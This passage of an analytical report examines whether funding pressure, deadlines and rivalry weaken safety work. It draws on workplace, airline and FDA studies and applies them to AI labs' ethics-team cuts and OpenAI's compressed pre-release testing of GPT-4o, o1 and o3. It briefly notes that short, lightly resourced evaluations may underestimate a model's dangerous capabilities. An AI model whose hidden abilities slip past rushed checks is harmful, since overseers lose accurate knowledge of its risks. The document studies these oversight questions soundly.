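The percentages make the effects look larger than they were. In the first two events, cash rose or fell by only about 30% of a standard deviation, so the difference between affected and unaffected workplaces was roughly 2% to 4%.

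The credit crisis is the closest of the three to a funding downturn. Credit became scarce in August 2007, and companies whose loans fell due in 2008 had trouble replacing them. It is also the weakest test, because the affected companies were in different industries from the comparison companies and their injury rates had already been following a different trend. Cohn and Wardlaw tried to correct for this by matching workplaces on one characteristic at a time, including the earlier trend in injuries. The increase in injuries appeared in every version and was statistically significant in all but one.

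Product safety seems to suffer as well. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They found similar results when they studied two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, and when they compared companies with more and less debt due when the credit crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, however, because a company has to find a fault and act on it first, and a company short of money might put that off. If so, the true effect on safety would be larger than the recalls suggest.

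Safety is easy to cut because maintenance, training and supervision cost money immediately, while their benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Safety managers told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to their work. The cuts may not save much in the end. Companies whose injury rate rose by one standard deviation were worth 6.1% less the following year, although bad management could explain both the injuries and the lower value.

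However, Filer and Golbe had reported in 2003 that companies with more debt committed fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking any rule an inspector checks. An AI lab could similarly run every test it has promised to run while putting less effort into each.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year, adjusting for flight length, the use of foreign airports and the general improvement in safety over the period. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would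 have meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The estimate is imprecise. If profits had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety.

An airline's size also seemed to matter. The same rise in margin went with about 16% to 21% fewer accidents among the smaller airlines in the sample, but had no clear effect among the largest. The accident figures alone are too noisy to prove this difference, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show it strongly. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors watch them more closely. If easier access to money is the reason, a financial squeeze should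 affect a small AI lab's testing more than Google's. Size would protect a large lab less if the reason is inspection, because no inspector watches AI labs as aviation authorities watch airlines.

### Booms and profit targets

Booms can also make workplaces less safe, as they do in mining. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used short-term swings in world commodity prices to study American metal mines. When prices rose, injury rates rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules. An hour spent on safety costs more in lost output when the metal is worth more. Shocks that gave mines extra cash without raising the value of production reduced injuries.

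Lack of money and pressure to produce can therefore both reduce safety, and in these mines the pressure to produce generally had the stronger effect. An AI lab with eager customers might cut its tests more in a boom than in a slump. A lab would face both pressures if its investors left while its customers kept buying.

Two other studies suggest that financial pressure harms safety most at companies that are close to a target. Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were near its profit goal, according to a summary by Brigham Young University. For each 10% that results were above or below the goal, an accident was 7% less likely. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Caskey and Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies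 that beat them comfortably or missed them completely.

A plausible reason is that a small saving on safety can be enough to reach a nearby target but not a distant one. Rose's finding that accidents fell as profits rose doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Rose used the level of profit and Madsen used the distance from a goal, which an airline with poor profits may still be about to meet. By the same reasoning, an AI lab about to close a funding round could be under more pressure to rush than one that investors have already abandoned. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a company that narrowly hits its forecast may have pushed its workers harder in ways that have little to do with the safety budget.

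Lenders can also apply pressure before a company has run out of money. Loan contracts contain conditions, called covenants, and breaking one gives the lender more power over the company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches, and attributed this to lenders' demands for cost cuts. A company in this position may still have cash but risks losing its funders' goodwill, so it is a closer match for a lab facing a difficult fundraising round than a company that can't pay its bills is.

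### Deadlines at the drug regulator

The best evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund additional FDA staff, and in return the FDA aims to review 90% of applications by a deadline. Drugs that offer a significant improvement get a priority review, which has a six-month deadline. The deadline for other drugs was originally twelve months and became ten after 1997. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

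Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA could have lost tens of millions of dollars in fees if it had missed the deadlines. The case is relevant to AI because, although the FDA is a public body with no drugs to sell, part of its income depended on finishing its safety reviews by a certain date.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before 1992, approval had been comparatively unlikely in the sixth month. For other drugs,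 approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth month after the deadline changed to ten.

Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines also made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. In their figures, 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having severe problems if the FDA added a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons.

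The FDA replied at once that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others.

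Those percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. In groups that small, four or five missing warnings make a large difference. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, far from Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides must have counted different approvals as close to a deadline.

The 2012 study covered a longer period, with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease each drug treats, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, the company's experience and whether the drug had a priority review. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, which would raise a 5% chance of a warning to about 15%. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that this estimate is very imprecise.

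Approval just before a deadline was still linked to later safety problems when Carpenter and colleagues compared these drugs with ones that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, when there were no deadlines. They made this comparison because difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later even if nobody rushed. They also looked at the FDA's meetings with outside advisers and concluded that the harm probably occurs at the end of a review, when officials should be working out what the label must warn about and how to manage the drug's risks. The equivalent at an AI lab would be the last round of safeguards and retesting after the main tests have found a problem.

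FDA staff were still not persuaded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data after correcting what they describe as several clear errors and adding variables they thought the study should have included. They found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so both sides had already argued about the question. The bunching of approvals is well established. Harm to safety is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how a small number of drugs are classified.

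A later study avoids part of this dispute because it doesn't use the official deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays. December accounts for 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice its share if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States, the figure is 15.07%, according to the American Economic Association.

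The drugs that regulators approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening events and deaths. Drugs approved at the end of the year had about twice as many adverse effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Widely used drugs produce more such reports, so the size of this effect depends heavily on how well the comparison adjusts for use.

Cohen and colleagues explain the pattern as "desk-clearing", in which officials hurry to meet internal targets before a holiday. No fee or budget depended on these dates, so a cluster of AI releases may not have a financial motive either. If several labs release models in December after short evaluations, they may be trying to impress investors before the year ends, or their staff may want to finish before the holidays.

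### Rivals without a funding problem

Researchers can study rivalry in academic science, where the prize is mainly credit for being first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

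Important proteins might just be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a structure's promise and its poor quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that racing caused at least part of it. Scientists in a race can lower the quality of their work even when they don't fear that their funding is about to end.

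### What young companies do when money is scarce or plentiful

Young biotechnology companies, like AI labs, spend heavily for years and rely on investors to cover the losses. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) covers 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their drugs did worse in the second phase and were less likely to win approval.

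The pattern was stronger at young companies with large cash reserves, which suggests that it wasn't caused by desperation to show investors some progress. Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers with only one promising drug don't want to give it up, and that plenty of cash lets them carry on. A shortage might have forced them to stop sooner. The study covers the decision to continue a trial. A weak drug still had to pass the FDA before patients could buy it, but an AI lab that is too attached to a weak model can release it without a similar check.

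Lerner, Shane and Tsai's *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003) examined 200 alliances that biotechnology companies formed between 1980 and 1995. When the stock market was supplying little money, the biotechnology company was more likely to give most of the control to its larger partner. These alliances were less successful, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered. Perhaps only the weaker companies signed deals in bad years, which would explain some of the poor results. Still, the study raises the possibility that in a downturn, an AI lab might give a cloud company some control over its release dates in exchange for money, which a focus on testing budgets would miss.

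Plentiful funding changes which companies get started. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, found that start-ups that received their first venture funding in a hot market were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more when they listed and held more patents. Investors apparently back riskier and more original ideas when money is plentiful, rather than just lowering their standards. The study didn't measure safety, but its findings mean that comparing labs founded in good and bad years would mix the effect of funding with differences between the labs themselves.

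### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

The evidence that a real shortage of money harms safety is fairly good. It covers injuries, recalls and accidents, and some of it comes from events that the companies didn't cause. The effects are mostly modest, around 5% to 12% for a typical change in a company's finances, but larger at small airlines. A similar effect would be almost impossible to detect at AI labs, because a frontier lab releases only a handful of major models a year, each different from the last. Rose's sample of about 980 accidents was barely enough to detect a 7% change.

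American law defines a workplace injury and requires employers to record it, and an airline accident involves deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage to an aircraft. No comparable definition exists for a safety failure in an AI model, and the lab itself decides what to count when it writes the system card. Less serious airline incidents leave more room for judgement, and in Rose's data the largest airlines reported more of them when profits were higher. They could have been less safe in good years, or more willing to report. Similarly, a lab that discloses more problems than its competitors could be less safe or more willing to disclose them.

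The drug deadlines also differ from a lab's release date in who controls them and who profits. Congress set up the system that produced the deadlines, the FDA couldn't move them, and the officials who made the decisions had no drug to sell. A lab can postpone its own release date, which should make a deadline less harmful, but it earns money from the release, and usually nobody outside the company can stop it. The FDA could also reject a drug, or miss the deadline for one application in ten, without losing its fees. A lab with a single model and a single funding round can less easily cancel or delay a release without losing funding.

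Hardly any of this research deals with a downturn that companies expected. Economists avoid such cases because a company that sees a shortage coming may change its behaviour in advance, which spoils any comparison of the years before and after. Cohn and Wardlaw chose the credit crisis partly because companies were unlikely to have foreseen it when they arranged their debts. Studying unexpected downturns makes the evidence more convincing, but it leaves out the situation of a lab that still has money and fears it will run short next year.

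Drug review deadlines are the closest comparison to an expected funding downturn, because reviewers know the date months ahead. Their approvals cluster just before the deadline, as models with a known closing date predict. A lab that has scheduled a share sale could well behave similarly. A lab with only a general fear of a crash has no such date, and neither the injury records nor the drug approvals contain a comparable case.

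## The technology downturn of 2022–23 and the cuts to AI ethics teams

The last completed downturn to reach companies that build AI began in 2022 and continued through 2023. During it, several large technology companies closed their AI ethics teams. These cuts do not clearly show that companies give up safety first when money is short, because not all of these companies were short of money, and by 2023 investors were putting billions of dollars into the leading AI labs.

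### How far funding fell

The Nasdaq composite, a share index made up largely of technology companies, fell 33.1% in 2022, while the broader S&P 500 fell 19.4% (MarketBeat, 2022). Venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young companies, shrank for two years in a row. American start-ups raised $348 billion in 2021 (The Star, *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy*, 2024). They raised $242.2 billion in 2022 and $170.6 billion in 2023, about half the 2021 total (Axios, *Venture capital investments fell in 2023*, 2024). Worldwide, venture funding fell 35% in 2022 (Fortune, 2023) and another 38% in 2023 (TechNode Global).

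Technology companies laid off 164,969 people in 2022 and 262,682 in 2023, according to NerdWallet (2024). Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft made the largest cuts in 2023.

The downturn affected AI companies too at first. Private investment in AI fell by 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023). Tech Brew (2024), using a narrower count, reported that AI start-ups raised $45.8 billion in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2023. About $18 billion of the 2023 total went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI, leaving roughly $32 billion for all the others, whose funding almost certainly fell.

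In 2023, funding became harder to raise for most start-ups but easier for the frontier labs. The downturn provides some evidence of how large technology companies treated safety staff while cutting costs. It provides much less evidence of how a frontier lab behaves when it expects investors to leave, because any fear of this among the frontier labs can have lasted only a few months.

### Why three companies cut their ethics teams

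Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists had looked for possible harms in the company's products since 2018. Meta moved most of them to other jobs but did not guarantee a place for everyone, as Taylor reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022).

In July, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that teams would shrink and that Meta would soon have to "get more done with fewer resources," which shows that the company expected leaner years at the time. But Zuckerberg was talking about the whole company, and Meta gave no reason for closing this team, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential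 harms to society'*.

Meta could easily have afforded to keep the team. If each member cost $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the team cost about $12 million a year, while Meta was investing $10 billion in the metaverse, its project for virtual worlds. The closure may also have continued a reorganisation announced in June, when Meta (2022) said it would hand many of its AI systems to its product groups and move a separate Responsible AI organisation into another team.

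Meta also cut staff who did not work on ethics. When it laid off 11,000 people that November, 13% of its workforce, it dismissed a 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability, according to VentureBeat. The September closure was most likely part of general cost-cutting by a company that expected a harder future. There is no sign that Meta wanted to release anything sooner.

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team audited the company's algorithms for bias and other harms. The company stopped using an automatic picture-cropping tool after the team found evidence of racial bias in it. Elon Musk completed the purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and about a week later the company dismissed all but one member of the team. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter was expected to lose around half of its roughly 7,500 employees, and that Musk also wanted to save up to $1 billion a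 year on infrastructure.

Twitter's layoffs were a general effort to save money, but the new owner still chose which teams to cut most. The company lost about half its staff overall, nearly all of its ethics team and all of its human rights team. A desire to release products sooner is a poor explanation for the ethics cuts, because the ethics team mostly studied algorithms that Twitter was already using.

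Former members of the ethics team said they hurried to publish their research because they feared Musk would close the team, according to Business Insider. "We knew we needed to do this before the acquisition closed," one said. Economic models predict this kind of rush before a known closing date, although the staff were publishing research rather than releasing a product. Their account does not show whether the quality of the research suffered.

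Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It peaked at about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes a recording of a subsequent meeting between the team and John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI. Montgomery said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying intense pressure to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed."

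Montgomery said that because of that pressure, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. He refused an employee's request to reconsider, saying that "the pressures remain the same," but promised that the team would not disappear. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the team in layoffs that affected 10,000 people.

The general layoff therefore removed only the last seven or so people. A manager gave speed as the reason for the earlier and larger cut, and Microsoft had plenty of money. By March 2023 it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that each percentage point of the search market it won from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Montgomery also hinted at pressures the team could not see, so budgets may have played some part. Still, this is the clearest of the three cases, and it suggests that rivalry drove the cuts.

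The October cut also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the race that followed the release can't explain it, although that race may have contributed to the final closure. Fortune (2023) suggested that Microsoft was removing "bothersome friction" during a period of manic competition.

### What the companies lost

Microsoft is also the only one of the three where the team's work can be linked to the release of an AI product. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to make pictures. They had found that a prompt with an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft replied that it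 had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo.

Microsoft also said that its total investment in responsible AI was growing. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that Microsoft kept a central office that set rules, and told Fortune that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. Meta said that most members of its former team now worked directly with product groups. Neither company published yearly figures for spending or staff, so it is impossible to tell whether either one cut its safety spending or only moved it.

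Moving ethics staff into product groups can still weaken them, because a specialist who reports to the product's manager may find it harder to argue for a delay. Former members of the Microsoft team also said that product staff often did not know how to apply the central office's rules without help.

Bove also lists cuts at Google, which disputed the report, and at Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. The list probably makes ethics teams look more exposed than they were, because reporters had little reason to cover companies that kept their ethics teams during layoffs. None of the three teams described here did the kind of work now done during an evaluation window, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Their closure is therefore evidence about safety staff in general, but only weak evidence about how long companies test frontier models.

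### The collapse of FTX

The downturn had a more direct effect on safety research outside the large companies. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had launched in February, planning to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). Roughly $30 million of its grants went to AI safety. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

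The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Some researchers who had already received money also risked having the bankruptcy court demand it back. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individuals who had lost their Future Fund grants move on to other work, in addition to grants to organisations.

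Few of these researchers had probably planned for the loss, so the FTX case shows the effect of a sudden shortage rather than an expected one. It also suggests that money for independent safety work can disappear at the same time as money for technology companies. FTX's wealth came from the cryptocurrency boom. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company's shares also fell sharply that year. If a lab cut its own testing in a downturn, outside testers might therefore be short of money too.

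FTX was also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. It had invested $500 million in the lab in 2022, in a funding round that Bankman-Fried led, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. Anthropic had received the money before FTX collapsed, so it lost no cash, only a possible source of future funding. The shares passed to the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy, who had to sell them to repay FTX's customers and other creditors.

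FTX's bankruptcy administrators waited to sell its stake in Anthropic until 2024, when investors were eager to own part of an AI lab. They sold most of it for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer, a company linked to an Abu Dhabi state fund, took nearly $500 million worth. Sales of the remaining shares brought the total to about $1.3 billion, according to Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. If the administrators had needed to sell in late 2022, the price would probably have been much lower, which could have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money from other investors.

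### The Claude model that Anthropic held back

A downturn does not always make labs hurry. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022, while technology shares were falling, but did not release it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research first. It began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

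Amodei later gave a fuller reason in a podcast interview reported by NDTV, saying the company feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Both accounts came after the decision and make Anthropic look good, but they agree with each other, and the company did give up the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI.

The case shows that a general downturn doesn't force a lab to release early. It is weaker evidence about a lab that fears for its own funding, because Anthropic had recently raised at least $500 million, so it risked little funding by waiting.

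Anthropic lost a major backer when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it was already a very successful competitor when Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's stated reason for the release date concerns competitors' models. There is no direct evidence that money influenced the date, though the timing alone would fit either explanation.

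OpenAI released ChatGPT near the bottom of the fall in technology shares, and within two months Microsoft had agreed to invest another $10 billion. Here too, the timing is consistent with a lab trying to impress an investor, but it does not show that OpenAI released ChatGPT for that reason.

Other technology companies then rushed to compete, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, roughly as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict.

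### Would a crash make stricter rules easier to pass?

Since then, some campaigners for limits on AI have argued that a crash in AI investment would be the best time to win them. They expect that AI executives would be busy saving their companies, the press would turn hostile and politicians would have less reason to listen to lobbyists. Artists, environmentalists, workers and experts on disinformation, who each have their own complaints about AI companies, could then jointly press for limits on computing power, stronger product liability, and independent audits of safety tests before a model goes on sale. Because the opportunity might last only a few months, the campaigners want to prepare for it even if a crash is unlikely.

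The hardest objection to answer is that a crash would make AI seem less dangerous. If the public decided that AI had been overhyped, politicians would see little need for rules against more powerful AI. Some supporters of the argument accept this and propose focusing on harms that people already see. Rules against those harms might still restrain AI companies, but liability for everyday mistakes gives a lab little reason to test for rare catastrophes.

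How serious this objection is depends on the cause of the crash. If models stopped improving, the public would have good reason to lose interest. But if labs ran into trouble because they had borrowed too much, while their models kept improving, people could still fear AI after investment fell.

The events of 2022–23 give the campaigners little encouragement. In March 2023, citing an "out-of-control race," Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. This was four months after ChatGPT appeared, when investors were already returning to the leading labs. ChatGPT seems to have created more demand for restraint than the fall in share prices had. The downturn had also weakened some of the people best placed to argue for safety, including the Future Fund's grantees and the ethics staff at Twitter and Microsoft.

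That downturn is an imperfect test because it was not a crash in AI itself. In an AI crash, the specialist labs might lose much of their influence, but Google and Microsoft could still fund lobbying from their other businesses. Governments might also rescue AI companies instead of restricting them, particularly if they saw AI as important to national security.

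## OpenAI's shortened tests of 2024 and 2025, when money was plentiful

OpenAI came out of the 2022–23 downturn with more money than before. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that the company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation. By spring 2025, its valuation had reached $300 billion. By mid-2026, it had raised more than $122 billion in about a year, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*.

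In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI reportedly gave its testers much less time than they had for GPT-4, released in March 2023. A lab that can raise money easily has little reason to fear that it will soon lose access to funding, so these releases help show how rivalry between labs can affect testing when no downturn is expected.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations and respond to images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to open its annual developer conference. People familiar with the launch told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose the date mainly to draw attention away from the AI features it expected Google to announce.

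One of them said the safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but said this date could not change.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic dangers. The tests took a single week, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

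OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough to complete them but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had foreseen the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff also rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as it was. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

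The fallback plan made the fixed date less dangerous, because OpenAI could have kept the date without releasing a version that had failed. The week of testing also covered only the final version, and outside testers had already seen earlier ones. A lab that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars to save a few days is short of time rather than money.

Still, the hurry left less time for the last stage of testing, when people decide what the results mean. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to study the results. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI launched the model on a preliminary assessment that it was safe, before staff had finished and verified all the tests. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm from deadlines in the FDA's drug reviews arose at a similar stage.

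One source said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might be too persuasive to meet OpenAI's own limit for release. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests and stood by its original "medium" risk rating. Outsiders had little information to judge by at launch, because OpenAI didn't publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, almost three months later.

Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users have since made a stronger accusation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of tests into a week because he feared OpenAI was falling behind. An earlier suit over a teenager's suicide also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff and brought the launch forward to beat Google, according to Tech Policy Press. These allegations are not fully independent of the press reports,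 since the Carrier complaint quotes the same remark about the launch party that the Washington Post had published two years earlier.

### o1 and the funding round

The most direct evidence that fundraising affected a release date concerns o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI released a preview of it on 12 September 2024, while negotiating with investors. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted it out almost as soon as its training ended, largely to prove to potential investors that OpenAI's models were better than its competitors'. Many of Murati's teams thought the model wasn't ready, and some staff considered it unsafe to release. The source said Altman overruled them.

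This account of Altman's motive comes from one anonymous person. OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who said that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that the company had delivered o1 safely. In the quoted remarks, they didn't discuss the investors.

The hurry may have affected OpenAI's final work on o1 more than the outside tests. OpenAI said in the system card that outside testers had access to various snapshots of the model for five or six weeks, from early August to mid-September. But OpenAI was still refining o1's answers weeks after the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues. Labs normally finish that work before release, and it makes a model safer as well as more helpful.

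There is no evidence in this account that Altman expected investors to leave. But a funding round also makes a release worth more. In the earlier worked example, doubling that value cuts the best testing time from 3.1 weeks to 1.5, even with no chance that the funding window will close. A lab that is raising money successfully could therefore shorten its tests much as a lab that fears a crash would.

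Rivalry also partly explains the shortened tests, since Altman reportedly wanted to show investors that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. If OpenAI had had no competitors, investors would probably have cared much less about a few more weeks of work on o1.

### o3 and the comparison with GPT-4

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days with new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the shortened testing "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for the risk that a model could help create biological weapons.

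Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the tests also complained that they had too few resources. OpenAI was then one of the best-funded private companies in the world, so a testing team's lack of resources is not good evidence that its lab is short of money.

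The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change. GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, according to the independent writer Gwern, and came out the following March. The six-month figure for GPT-4 therefore covers most of the time between the end of training and release, when OpenAI was also still working on the model's behaviour. The figure for o3 is how long some testers had access, but others, such as METR, had two weeks or more.

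OpenAI also had little experience with models as capable as GPT-4 when it began testing GPT-4. By the time it tested o3, it had already released o1 and could reuse many of the same tests. A fair comparison would need the total testing times, which OpenAI has not published.

METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and that more effort would probably have gotten better performance from the model. If so, the tests could have underestimated any dangerous abilities o3 had.

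OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made its work faster. This is reasonable in principle, because a lab with better tests can release sooner and more safely. If tests in the worked example remove risk twice as fast, the best testing time falls from 3.1 weeks to 2.2, and the share of accident risk left at release falls from 21% to 11%.

How well this applies to OpenAI depends on what its automated tests can find. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates "scalable evaluations", which are automated, from "deep dives", which include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside groups. Every model the framework covers must go through the automated tests. If the results stay below levels OpenAI has set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that nothing more is needed, so the slower deep dives are optional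 for many models.

Automated tests are good at checking for dangers that somebody has already thought of. GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to a source cited by Windows Central. A week of fast, automated tests might miss capabilities like these. OpenAI says that periodic deep dives check whether the automated tests are measuring the right things, but the value of these deep dives depends on how often OpenAI does them.

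OpenAI also linked the automation to its release schedule. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that tests had to keep up. This reason for shortening tests need not involve rivals or funding, since a lab that makes six small improvements a year can't test each one for six months. But rivals still influence how often a lab releases its improvements.

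### A rule for relaxing safeguards

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. A model's capabilities would count as dangerous, for example, if it could give someone with only basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

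The clause's reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which a lab has less reason to hold back if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. If criminals can already get help from an unprotected model, they gain less from a second one. However, if a competitor has almost no safeguards, the minimum for OpenAI's own is also very low. The main protection is then the condition that overall risk must not rise, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

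The clause covers safeguards and does not mention the length of tests. But it is rare written evidence, from before the clause was ever used, that a competitor's behaviour can change a lab's safety requirements. Although the clause makes no exception for a shortage of money, this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave in a downturn, because no company would want to publish such an exception.

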